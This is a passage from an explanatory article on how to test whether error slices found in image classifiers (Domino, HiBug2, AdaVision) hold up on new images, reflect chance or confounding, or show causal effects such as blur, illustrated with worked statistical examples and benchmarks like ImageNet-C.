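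The model was 88% accurate on the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but 58% accurate on all images of broccoli. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher, and these are also easy for the model. Many other kinds of broccoli picture look hard by comparison. The ranking in the table's last row has the opposite effect, because it favours pictures in which the object is less typical. In a trial with five descriptions, the model was 30% accurate on the images that this ranking found to fit them and 47% accurate on those found with the ordinary ranking.

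Domino did better than random errors under all three procedures, so its advantage seems reliable. The 73% is much less certain. The researchers also drew their images from the same test set that the algorithms had searched. Some of the images used to form a hypothesis could therefore reappear in its test, which would make the hypothesis look more accurate than it is.

### Why coherent slices can mislead

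For slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the students selected about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description, compared with about 9 for random errors. They also found the two methods' slices easier to describe. But for these slices, the number of fitting images was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Its rank correlation was 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis passed the 20-point test, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall for the two methods.

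Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the methods choose images, the problem shown earlier with the 40 missed boats. Suppose a test set has 200 pictures taken in snow and the model gets 40 of them wrong, an error rate of 20%, the same as on everything else. A slice discovery method looks for errors that resemble one another and returns 20 of the snowy pictures, 14 of which the model got wrong. The slice is coherent because all 20 pictures show snow, and its 70% error rate makes snow look hard for the model. But on a new sample of snowy pictures, the model would again get about 20% wrong.

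A standard significance test on the slice would be even more misleading, because it assumes the 20 pictures were drawn at random, when the method chose them partly because the classifier got them wrong. Under that assumption, the chance of 14 or more errors would be about one in half a million, and the developer might conclude that snow must matter.

Better captions can't solve this problem, since "snow" correctly describes the 20 pictures. More coherent groups can't solve it either. Chen and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues' study as evidence that clustering methods struggle to produce coherent slices, and present the coherence of HiBug2's slices as an advantage. For this problem, HiBug2's greater advantage is that it counts every image with a given tag, including those the model classifies correctly.

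People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, even though two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators considered them synonymous. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. A developer who asks only one colleague to describe a slice may therefore miss other plausible hypotheses, each of which needs its own test.

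### Testing Domino's phrases on web images

The students wrote their own descriptions, so the study didn't test the phrases that Domino produces. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues tested those phrases in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), using a large ImageNet classifier, ViT-H/14, and the smaller ResNet-50. For six objects, including bananas and brooms, they took 30 phrases from each of two versions of Domino. They searched for each phrase in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, and labelled the first 50 images that matched it.

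Many phrases made no sense or didn't refer to the right object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". This was true of 62% of the phrases from one version and 33% from the other, and the team left them out. The table shows the average failure rates on the rest:

| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web images of the six objects in general | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet's own test images | 11.5% | 23.7% |
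| Web images fitting Domino's phrases, two versions | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| Web images fitting AdaVision's descriptions | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's phrases picked out images that were harder than general web images, which are the fairer comparison because they come from the same source and the same rule decides what counts as a failure. Gao and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in concluding that the phrases' failure rates are close to the baselines. Still, the average gap was between 5 and 10 points, short of the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues had used to define an error slice. Some sensible phrases also described fairly easy images. For "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new images.

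AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues built, tests descriptions on new images during the search for failures. The user proposes a description, the tool finds matching web images, and the user marks which ones the classifier gets wrong. The tool then looks for more images like the failures, and the user revises the description. If the user proposed "snow", the tool would soon find snowy images that the classifier gets right.

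The failure rates in the table exclude images users had seen while searching. ViT-H/14 also failed on about 23% of pictures that the team collected from Google image search for the same descriptions. These descriptions therefore held up on a second source of images. However, they took a person's time to produce, and the team had kept only the five with the most failures for each object.

### Phrases that look bad by chance

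A method that tests many phrases will also find some that look bad by luck, even if it counts every image that fits. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of images wrong whatever they show, and a developer tests 500 phrases on 50 images each. On average, each phrase will have ten errors. The probability that a phrase has 15 or more is

$$P(X\ge 15)=\sum_{k=15}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{50-k}\approx 0.06.$$

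About 30 of the 500 phrases will therefore show an error rate of 30% or more, although none of them describes a weakness. If the developer tests those 30 on 50 new images each, their error rates will average 20%, and only about two will reach 30% again.

Error rates measured on smaller groups vary more. With ten images per phrase, about 12% of the phrases would show an error rate of 40% or more even though the true rate is 20%. HiBug2 accepts groups of ten images and can search millions of tag combinations, so some of the groups it reports probably have high error rates only by chance.

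Researchers who work with tabular data have dealt with this for years. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that many slices of a small sample can look problematic by chance alone, and compares three statistical corrections on census data.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give a recent example with a language model. They looked for properties of questions that went with wrong answers in a benchmark of long documents. Of 34 candidate properties, 20 showed a difference in error rates of at least ten points. The largest difference they followed up was 36 points. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if they had tested only that property, but it would have failed a correction for testing 34. On questions they had kept aside, the difference was 5 points.

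### How to confirm a description

The most important safeguard is to split the images before the search starts. The developer looks for descriptions in one part and measures accuracy on the other. This protects against both chance findings and selection within a slice, as long as the developer chooses the new images by the description alone and doesn't revise it after seeing the results. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a two-class classifier performs unusually, works this way. It compares each group in the second part with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance.

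For most of PRIME's tag combinations, accuracy was still much lower on unseen pictures, which shows that descriptions can hold up on new images. PRIME was limited to fairly large groups with a large drop in accuracy, and such groups are less likely to arise by chance.

Testing many descriptions also calls for a correction. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 500 phrases and an overall risk of 5%, each phrase must pass at the 0.01% level. In the example above, a phrase would need 23 errors in 50 images. Even a phrase with a true error rate of 40%, double the normal rate, would pass less than a quarter of the time.

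The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more forgiving, because it aims to limit the share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the $L$ phrases by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the phrase had no effect. It then finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)}\le \frac{q\,r}{L},$$

and accepts the first $r$ phrases, where $q$ is the share of false findings the developer will tolerate. Repantis and colleagues tested it by shuffling a model's errors among the questions, so that any pattern had to be false. With $q$ at 10%, the procedure still reported at least one pattern in 5% to 7% of the trials. When they also required a difference of at least ten points in the same direction on separate data, this fell to about 1.5%.

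Strict tests also miss real weaknesses, so a description that fails one may still be correct. Repantis and colleagues set their threshold by shuffling the properties. They simulated this procedure with 55 to 80 questions in each half of the data, and it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be between 36 and 47 points, depending on the set-up, for the procedure to confirm it about 80% of the time.

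A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If a classifier gets 15 of 50 fresh blurry images wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate on such images runs from about 19% to 44%. The classifier might have no special difficulty with blurry images, or its error rate on them might be double the usual 20%. With 60 errors in 200 images, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%, which excludes 20%.

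Newer papers on image models don't always report whether their descriptions predict errors on new images. Konforti and colleagues (2026) measured how well CB-SLICE and other methods recovered known slices, but judged slices that matched no known group only by inspection. Zhang and colleagues found that GH-ESD's test for a rising error rate scored 3.7% better on average than a simple threshold on the error rate, but the score measured only agreement with slices that researchers had defined. The most direct evidence on how often Domino's descriptions hold up still comes from the 2022 and 2023 studies.

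Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing people counter-examples while they are still forming a hypothesis. Most tools retrieve more images like the failures, which can reinforce a mistaken idea. In the snow example, the developer could ask for snowy pictures that the model classifies correctly and would find 160. Several students in the study had asked for something similar, because they couldn't tell from the 20 images in a slice whether their description was any good.

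## What would it mean for a reported condition to cause the errors?

Suppose a developer has confirmed on new images that a classifier does worse on blurry pictures. "Blur is a problem for this classifier" could then mean any of these things:

- Blurry images fail more often than sharp ones.
- Blur in an image makes this classifier more likely to get it wrong.
- The classifier is sensitive to blur because its training set had too few blurry images.

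The confirmation on new images shows only that the classifier fails more often on blurry images. A better camera would prevent these errors only if the blur itself causes them. Someone planning to collect blurry training images also needs to know whether such images keep enough detail to classify, because extra training can't restore detail that blur has removed.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, raise the same problem for classifiers that guess gender from faces. If a system makes most of its errors on dark-skinned women, engineers might add more pictures of them to the training set. But the new pictures might not help much if the errors come from something else the misclassified photos have in common, such as short hair.

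### The observed gap and the causal effect

Let $E$ be 1 when the classifier gets an image wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Let $B$ be 1 for a blurry image and 0 for a sharp one. The observed gap is

$$\text{gap}=P(E=1\mid B=1)-P(E=1\mid B=0),$$

the error rate among the blurry images minus the error rate among the sharp ones. This is the performance gap from earlier, written with error rates in place of accuracies. The causal effect on the error rate is

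$$\text{effect}=P(E=1\mid do(B=1))-P(E=1\mid do(B=0)).$$

The notation $do(B=1)$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means making every image blurry while changing nothing else about it. The observed gap compares images that happen to be blurry with images that happen to be sharp, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and the classifier's errors depend only on the size of the object. It gets 40% of small objects wrong and 5% of large ones, whether or not the image is blurry. But most of the blurry images show small objects:

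| | Blurry images | Sharp images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small object | 160 (64 errors) | 160 (64 errors) |
| Large object | 40 (2 errors) | 640 (32 errors) |
| All | 200 (66 errors, 33%) | 800 (96 errors, 12%) |

The observed gap is 21 points, twice the margin that Domino requires for an error slice, but the causal effect of blur is zero. The classifier would still get 162 of the 1,000 images wrong if someone blurred them all or sharpened them all. Size is a confounder that accounts for the whole gap.

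Now suppose that blur adds 10 percentage points to the error rate in each size group. The blurry images then have 80 errors on small objects and 6 on large ones, which is 86 out of 200, or 43%. The gap grows to 31 points, but blur causes only 10 of them. A developer who took the whole gap as the effect of blur would expect a better camera to prevent 62 errors on these 200 images, but it would prevent only 20.

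Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose blur still adds 10 points, but the blurry images show 20 small objects and 180 large ones, while the sharp images show 400 of each. The blurry images fail 18.5% of the time and the sharp ones 22.5%, even though blur raises the error rate in both size groups. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) studies reversals of this kind, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A slice discovery method would have no basis for reporting blur here, so a condition can harm a classifier without being flagged.

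### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, apply the same idea to a classifier's output. For a property $C$, such as blur, they define the *causal concept effect* as

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\right]-\mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\right].$$

Here $I$ is an image, $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for it, such as the probability it assigns to "boat", and $g$ is the process that produces the images. The formula gives the average output with the property present minus the average output with it absent. Replacing $f(I)$ with $E$ gives the causal effect on the error rate.

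The subscript $g$ matters because there is often more than one way to produce a property. A shaken camera blurs an image in one direction, while a common software filter blurs it in all directions. A classifier might handle one kind of blur and fail on the other, so a figure for "the effect of blur" should be reported with the method used to produce the blur. The definition also assumes that one property can be changed without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when properties exclude each other. For instance, nobody can blur a photo of a cat and keep every hair visible.

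They tested the definition on artificial pictures, each showing one red or green bar. The classifier had to decide whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. Since a program drew the pictures, the team could change a bar's colour, keep everything else fixed, and measure the effect exactly. They compared it with the same difference calculated without intervening, which is the observed gap in the classifier's output between red and green bars:

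| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Observed gap in output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network does not use colour at all. The gap of 0.21 arises because more of the red bars are horizontal, so a network that uses only direction still outputs "horizontal" more often for red bars. In the last row, the network does use colour, but the observed gap is almost twice the effect of colour.

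A condition can affect the network's output without changing the overall error rate. In the last row, painting every bar red would push the network towards "horizontal". This would prevent errors on horizontal bars and cause errors on vertical ones, and with equal numbers of both, the changes could cancel out. A developer who measured only the overall error rate might then conclude that colour has no effect, so it is safer to calculate the effect separately for each class.

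### Whether the training data are to blame

The bar experiment also gives evidence about the effect of the training data. Goyal and colleagues trained a network of the same kind on each mix of colours, and each network's reliance on colour depended on the mix. Choosing the mix is an intervention on the training data, so the skewed colours very likely caused the networks to use colour.

A skewed training set doesn't always have this result. In another version of the experiment, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the network still learned to ignore colour when it had enough training images. The team also pasted an object into photographs of rooms. When two types of room were easy to tell apart, the network ignored the object, even if the object appeared mostly in one of them. It relied on the object only when the team chose two types that were hard to tell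 apart, bathrooms and showers.

Retraining the classifier with blurry images added directly tests whether a shortage of them in the original training set made it sensitive to blur. Counting the blurry images in that set can't show this. A fair comparison also needs a version trained with the same number of extra sharp images, because more data of any kind might reduce the errors.

Some gaps would remain even with perfect training. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study models that predict patients' medical outcomes. They prove that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups that differ in health or other characteristics. If one group has more borderline cases, for example, any predictor will make more mistakes on it. The same reasoning applies to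 blurry images if they include more borderline cases than sharp ones.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The causal effect is an average, so it doesn't show how many answers blur changes from right to wrong. An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that blur makes 10% of the answers wrong and corrects none. It could also mean that blur makes 15% wrong and corrects 5%, perhaps by hiding a distracting background.

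Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, work with three probabilities about individual cases. Let $E_{\text{blurry}}$ be 1 if the classifier would get an image wrong when the image is blurry, and let $E_{\text{sharp}}$ be 1 if it would get the same image wrong when sharp. Applied to blur, the definitions are:

- The *probability of necessity* is $P(E_{\text{sharp}}=0\mid B=1,E=1)$. Among blurry images that the classifier got wrong, it is the share that it would have got right if they had been sharp.
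- The *probability of sufficiency* is $P(E_{\text{blurry}}=1\mid B=0,E=0)$. Among sharp images that the classifier got right, it is the share that blur would spoil.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is $P(E_{\text{blurry}}=1,\,E_{\text{sharp}}=0)$. Among all images, it is the share for which the answer is wrong when the image is blurry and right when it is sharp.

In the example where blur adds 10 points to the error rate, we assume that blur never corrects a wrong answer. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Of the 86 errors on blurry images, 66 would remain if the images were sharp, so blur caused 20 of them and the probability of necessity is 20/86, or 23%. The classifier gets 704 of the 800 sharp images right and would get 80 of these wrong if they were blurry, so the probability of sufficiency is 80/704, or 11%. These 20 blurry images and 80 sharp images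 make up 100 of the 1,000 images, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 10%.

Ignoring object size would give a very different probability of necessity. Epidemiologists often estimate the share of cases due to an exposure by dividing the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed people by the risk among the exposed. Here that gives (43 − 12)/43, or 72%, attributing 62 of the 86 errors to blur. Tian and Pearl show that this calculation gives the probability of necessity if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents a case. They add that people who use it rarely state these assumptions.

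Without assumptions, the data only give a range. Tian and Pearl prove that the PNS can't exceed $P(B=1,E=1)+P(B=0,E=0)$, which is 0.086 + 0.704 = 79% in the example. The lower limit is zero, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes as vacuous, since no probability can be below zero anyway. The range narrows a lot if the developer has recorded object size and size is the only confounder. *Causality in the Can* (2024), a study of diet drinks and body weight, gives limits for this situation that work group by group:

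$$\sum_z P(z)\max\{0,\;p_1(z)-p_0(z)\}\;\le\;\text{PNS}\;\le\;\sum_z P(z)\min\{p_1(z),\;1-p_0(z)\}.$$

Here $z$ is the size group, $P(z)$ is its share of all images, and $p_1(z)$ and $p_0(z)$ are the error rates on its blurry and sharp images. In the example, 32% of images show small objects and 68% show large ones. The share of images that blur would cause the classifier to get wrong is therefore at least 0.32 × 0.10 + 0.68 × 0.10 = 10% and at most 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.15 = 26.2%.

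Medical researchers need such limits because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. But a developer can run a classifier on the same photo before and after blurring it and see whether the answer changes. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) counts such changes across edited images to estimate both the PNS and the causal concept effect. For blur, though, the probability of sufficiency is easier to measure than the probability of necessity, because a developer can blur a sharp photo but can't fully recover the sharp version of a photo that was blurry from the start.

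### When the reported condition is an absence

"Collapsed lungs without a chest drain" is a harder test for these definitions, because the description names something that isn't in the image. In the usual account, the classifier uses the drain as a sign of disease and misses patients who don't have one, but it isn't clear in what sense the missing drain causes those errors.

Suppose someone could add drains to X-rays or remove them without changing anything else. Suppose also that the classifier misses 10% of collapsed lungs when the X-ray shows a drain and 50% when it doesn't, and that it raises a false alarm on 30% of healthy lungs with a drain and 5% without one. Removing the drain then raises the error rate for collapsed lungs by 40 percentage points, so the missing drain causes errors under the definition. For healthy lungs, removing the drain lowers the error rate by 25 points.

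If half the films show a collapsed lung, the average effect of removing the drain is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 25, or 7.5 more errors per 100 films. If only one film in ten shows a collapsed lung, the average is 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 25, or 18.5 fewer errors per 100 films. The classifier is the same in both cases, but removing the drain appears to increase errors in one set of films and reduce them in the other. This is another reason to calculate the effect for each class separately.

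The effect on the output is easier to interpret here. Adding a drain raises the share of films that the classifier labels "collapsed lung" from 50% to 90% among sick patients and from 5% to 30% among healthy ones. One would expect both increases from a classifier that treats a drain as a sign of disease.

The formula can't show whether the absence of a drain or its presence causes the errors, because the effect of removing a drain is the effect of adding one with the sign reversed. The false alarms on healthy lungs with drains help to settle this. If untreated collapsed lungs were simply harder to see, the classifier would miss more of them, but that wouldn't explain the false alarms. A developer who reads "no chest drain" in a report should therefore also check healthy films that show a drain.

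Goyal and colleagues give a similar example with glasses. They trained a classifier to distinguish men from women on faces in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one test face with glasses, the classifier's probability of "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when a generative model removed the glasses. For a classifier trained on a nearly balanced mix, the same kind of edit to another face changed the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92. An error search on the biased classifier might well report "women without glasses", although the cause is the classifier's reliance on glasses.

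The intervention also needs to change the image and not the scene. Removing the tube from a real patient could let the lung collapse further, which would change the disease as well as the image.

### Other ways to get a false lead

Wrong labels, like confounders, can make a harmless condition look harmful. Annotators probably make more mistakes on blurry images, so suppose they mislabel 10% of those and 2% of the sharp ones. A classifier that is always right would then have a measured error rate 8 points higher on blurry images. Images with two defensible labels cause the same problem when the test set accepts only one. In both cases, someone should look at a sample of the supposed errors before asking what caused them.

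The tags may be wrong too. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of night scenes wrong and 10% of day scenes, and blur makes no difference. A tagger labels half of the 200 night scenes blurry, along with 5% of the 800 day scenes. The classifier fails on 34 of the 140 images tagged blurry, or 24%, and on 12% of the rest. This 12-point gap comes entirely from darkness, and it would appear even if every image were sharp.

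Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, found that four common automatic measures of image quality were poor predictors of classifier errors. They took ImageNet pictures that other researchers had degraded in known ways, such as with noise or blur, and used each quality score to predict whether three image classifiers would label the picture correctly. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.60, close to guessing. They conclude that the scores probably respond to different features of the image than the classifiers do. A weak link between a quality score and errors is therefore poor evidence that quality doesn't matter, and a strong link might reflect something else that the score picks up.

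The way people collected the images can also link a condition to errors it doesn't cause. Suppose 20% of 1,000 photos are blurry, and 10% of both the blurry and the sharp photos show a rare subject. A website keeps all the sharp photos but deletes the blurry ones unless they show a rare subject. All 20 remaining blurry photos then have rare subjects, compared with 80 of the 800 sharp ones. If the classifier gets 40% of rare subjects and 5% of common ones wrong, whether or not the photo is blurry, it will fail on 40% of the blurry photos and 8.5% of the sharp ones. The error rates differ by more than 30 points only because of which photos the website deleted.

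Statisticians call this selection bias, and it is hard to correct without knowing the selection rule. Pfohl and colleagues show that it can invalidate both simple group comparisons and more careful tests that hold other variables fixed, unless the researcher makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

### What existing photographs can show

A developer who has recorded the likely confounders can adjust for them without altering any images. The simplest method, *stratification*, compares blurry and sharp images within each group and averages the differences:

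$$\sum_z P(z)\,\bigl[P(E=1\mid B=1,z)-P(E=1\mid B=0,z)\bigr].$$

In the first version of the example, blurry and sharp images have the same error rate within each size group, so the result is zero. In the second version, the result is 10 points. If size is the only confounder, the formula gives the causal effect.

*Matching* pairs each blurry image with a sharp one that has an object of the same size. The blurry images show 160 small and 40 large objects, so the matched sharp images do too, and the classifier makes 66 errors on these sharp images. *Weighting* keeps all the sharp images but counts each image of a small object four times and each image of a large object as a quarter, so that small objects make up 80% of both groups. The weighted error rate of the sharp images is then 33%, the same as for the blurry images in the first version. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting such weighted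 results alongside the ordinary comparison of groups.

These methods can give different answers when blur affects some images more than others. If blur added 20 points for small objects and nothing for large ones, stratification would give 0.32 × 20 = 6.4 points, the average effect over all images. Matching would give 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, the average effect on the images that are already blurry. The matching result estimates how much a better camera would help with the blurry images.

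*Regression* handles many recorded properties at once. Balakrishnan and colleagues model the error on image $i$ as

$$e^i=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j x^i_j+\epsilon^i,$$

where each $x^i_j$ is 1 if the image has property $j$ and 0 if not, and $\epsilon^i$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the causal effect of property $j$ under three conditions. The equation has to fit the data reasonably well. It has to include every relevant property. It must also leave out any property that $j$ itself influences. For example, blur does its damage partly by removing fine texture, so an equation that included "visible texture" could make blur look harmless.

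Because errors are coded as 0 or 1, Balakrishnan and colleagues used logistic regression in practice, which models the odds of an error. In the running example, blur adds 10 percentage points to the error rate in both size groups, but it multiplies the odds of an error by 1.5 for small objects and by about 3.4 for large ones. A logistic regression with one coefficient for blur would estimate a value between the two and fit neither group exactly.

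All these methods can adjust only for what someone has recorded, which is their main weakness. Suppose a developer finds that a classifier fails 10 percentage points more often on blurry images than on sharp ones within each size group. Blur could have caused this, but the figures would be the same if blur had no effect and darkness raised the failure rate by 20 points, provided that 60% of the blurry images and 10% of the sharp ones in each group were dark. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounders for natural photographs, so they prefer to intervene on the images.

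Adjustment also fails where there are no comparable images. If every night scene in a collection is blurry, the collection can't show how the classifier would do on a sharp night scene. A regression will still produce a coefficient, but only by assuming that blur has the same effect at night as by day. The problem gets worse with more confounders. Ten yes-or-no properties divide a test set into 1,024 possible groups, so in a set of 1,000 images, most groups would have one image or none.

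The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is a collection of portraits of politicians from Scandinavia and Africa. In 2017, researchers used it to test three commercial systems that classify gender. The systems made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that almost none of the light-skinned women in the collection have short hair, so researchers can't use these photos to separate the effect of skin colour from that of hair length.

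The team then generated artificial faces in which skin tone, hair length and gender varied more independently, and tested two of its own networks that had shown the same pattern of errors on the portraits. On 5,335 artificial adult faces, the networks made more errors on women with short hair, while skin tone had no consistent effect. This is good evidence that the portraits were misleading about what caused these two networks' errors. It doesn't show the same for the commercial systems, which the team didn't test on the artificial faces. The team also noticed afterwards that earrings, which it hadn't recorded, might have affected the results.

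Noisy tags are a less obvious problem. In the first version of the example, where blur has no effect, suppose that a tagger gets the object's size wrong in 20% of images. Among images tagged "small", blurry ones fail 37.9% of the time and sharp ones 22.5%. Among images tagged "large", the figures are 22.5% and 7.1%. The gap is about 15 points in both groups, so adjusting for the tagged size removes only about a quarter of the original 21 points. A developer might easily conclude that blur has a large effect even after adjusting for size.

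Asking a second model for better tags may not help, because it may have learned the same associations from its own training data. For this reason, Balakrishnan and colleagues had five people judge each attribute of each face.

Adjustment is still worth doing before any experiment because it takes little work. If the gap disappears when the comparison holds one well-measured property fixed, that property is a more likely cause than blur. If the gap remains, blur could still be the cause, but so could anything nobody recorded. Olesen and colleagues learned a good deal from this kind of adjustment when they balanced the presence of chest drains between men and women.

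### Wording that goes further than the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often describe their results in stronger causal terms than their methods support. They use Pearl's "causal ladder", which sorts questions by the evidence they need. The lowest rung covers association, such as whether blur and errors occur together. The next covers intervention, such as whether blurring images changes the error rate. The highest covers counterfactuals, such as whether the classifier would have recognised a particular boat in a sharper photo. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one.

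To see how common the problem is, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method had shown, and 12.4% of the claims were two rungs higher than the method supported. The 53.5% share fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may simply be conventional in the field. They warn against reading this share as a sign that the papers' findings are unreliable. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. The papers were about the inner workings of language models, so the figures don't carry over directly to research on image slices.

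Findings about image errors can be overstated in the same way. Researchers who group a classifier's mistakes and find the word "blurry" have evidence of an association, but it is natural for them to write that the classifier "fails because of blur". Even an intervention may support a weaker claim than it seems to, because, as Joshi and colleagues stress, showing that a cause is sufficient doesn't show that it is necessary. In the running example, a developer could prove by experiment that blur causes errors even if most of the errors on blurry images had another cause.

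An early test of what causes misclassification drew a broader conclusion than its evidence supported. Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, suspected that the network VGG16 mistook ships for planes because of the background. They found the background pixels that most influenced its answer and blacked out the areas around them, and the network then answered "ship". They concluded that changing the cause had reduced the misclassification rate, but they had shown only two images. The network had misclassified both, and they had erased the pixels that most influenced the wrong answer, so a change of answer isn't surprising. To show that backgrounds raise the error rate, they would have needed to alter the backgrounds of many ships, including ones the network already classified correctly, and count the answers that changed in each direction.

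## What do blurring an image and lowering its contrast show?

A developer can blur a photo or lower its contrast with a short formula, without moving or resizing the object or replacing the background. This makes blur and contrast the easiest reported conditions to test by intervention. Changing most other properties takes a generative model, which may alter more of the picture than intended.

### The two operations

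Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness at column $x$ and row $y$, the blurred image is

$$I_{\text{blur}}(x,y)=\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)\,I(x-u,\,y-v).$$

This operation is called convolution. The table of weights $K$, which add up to 1, is the kernel, and its shape determines the kind of blur. In Gaussian blur, the weights fall off smoothly with distance. A disc of equal weights imitates an out-of-focus lens, and weights along a line imitate a moving camera. For example, if a row of pixels crossing a sharp edge has the values 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, the weights ¼, ½, ¼ change them to 0, 0, 25, 75, 100, 100, making the edge more gradual.

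Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the image's mean brightness $m$:

$$I_{\text{low}}=m+c\,(I-m),$$

where $c$ is between 0 and 1. If the mean is 120 and $c$ is 0.2, pixels at 20 and 220 move to 100 and 140.

Drenkow and Unberath draw a causal graph for tests of this kind, in which the degraded image depends on the original image, the type of degradation and its severity. The classifier's answer depends only on the degraded image. Nothing in the scene influences the type or severity, because the researcher chooses both. In collected photos, darkness can lead to both blur and errors, but it can't distort this test because the sharp and blurred copies show the same scene in the same light.

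### Running the test

The developer starts with sharp images of the same class as the flagged slice, ideally with a similar mix of object sizes and lighting. They blur a copy of each image to match the blur in the slice, run the classifier on each original and its blurred copy, and compare the two answers.

Measuring the strength of the blur in the slice is the hardest step. *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur*, a 2024 paper on finding moving objects in image collections, computes the blur level of artificial images with a formula. Computing it wasn't feasible for real footage, so the researchers sorted the real images by eye into six levels. A developer could similarly blur a few sharp photos at known strengths and ask several people which one best matches each image in the slice.

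An automatic quality score is a risky substitute, since the standard scores barely predict classifier errors. Drenkow and Unberath built a new score by using CLIP to compare each image with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and taking the highest similarity as the image's quality. It predicted whether each of three classifiers would be correct with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69, higher than any of the standard scores. But when they analysed each class separately, none of the scores did much better than guessing. Much of the new score's success may therefore come from some classes being harder than others, so it doesn't measure blur alone.

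Suppose the developer tests 400 images and gets these results:

| | Blurred copy right | Blurred copy wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sharp copy right | 280 | 60 |
| Sharp copy wrong | 12 | 48 |

Blur spoiled 60 answers and corrected 12, so the error rate rose by (60 − 12)/400, or 12 percentage points. If blur had no effect on the error rate, the 72 changes should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

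$$\frac{(60-12)^2}{60+12}=\frac{2304}{72}=32.$$

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and a value of 32 or more less than once in ten million. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 8 to 16 points.

The pairs also let researchers directly estimate two probabilities that they can usually only bound. The 60 spoiled answers are 15% of all the images, which estimates the probability of necessity and sufficiency for this blur. They are 18% of the 340 sharp images that the classifier got right, which estimates the probability of sufficiency.

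Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, divide the outcomes further, separating images where the classifier keeps the same wrong answer from those where it switches to a different wrong one. They also track its confidence on images it still classifies correctly. Suppose a hospital accepts a classifier's answer only when its confidence is above 80%, and sends the other images to a radiologist. Blur could then greatly increase the radiologist's workload by lowering the classifier's confidence, even if its answers stayed the same.

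The developer should repeat the test at several strengths, because the effect may appear only above a certain level. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), which tested three levels of Gaussian blur, a model that answers questions about images had an accuracy of 59.3% and 59.8% at the two lower levels and 55.3% at the highest. If the images in a slice were blurred only at the middle level, the drop at the highest level would be weak evidence that blur caused the slice's errors.

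### The common-corruptions benchmark

The best-known standard version of this test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of degradation to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. Four types are blurs that imitate poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and movement towards the object. Another changes the contrast, and the rest include noise, snow, fog and JPEG compression.

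Let $E_{s,c}$ be a classifier's error rate under degradation $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides this by the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

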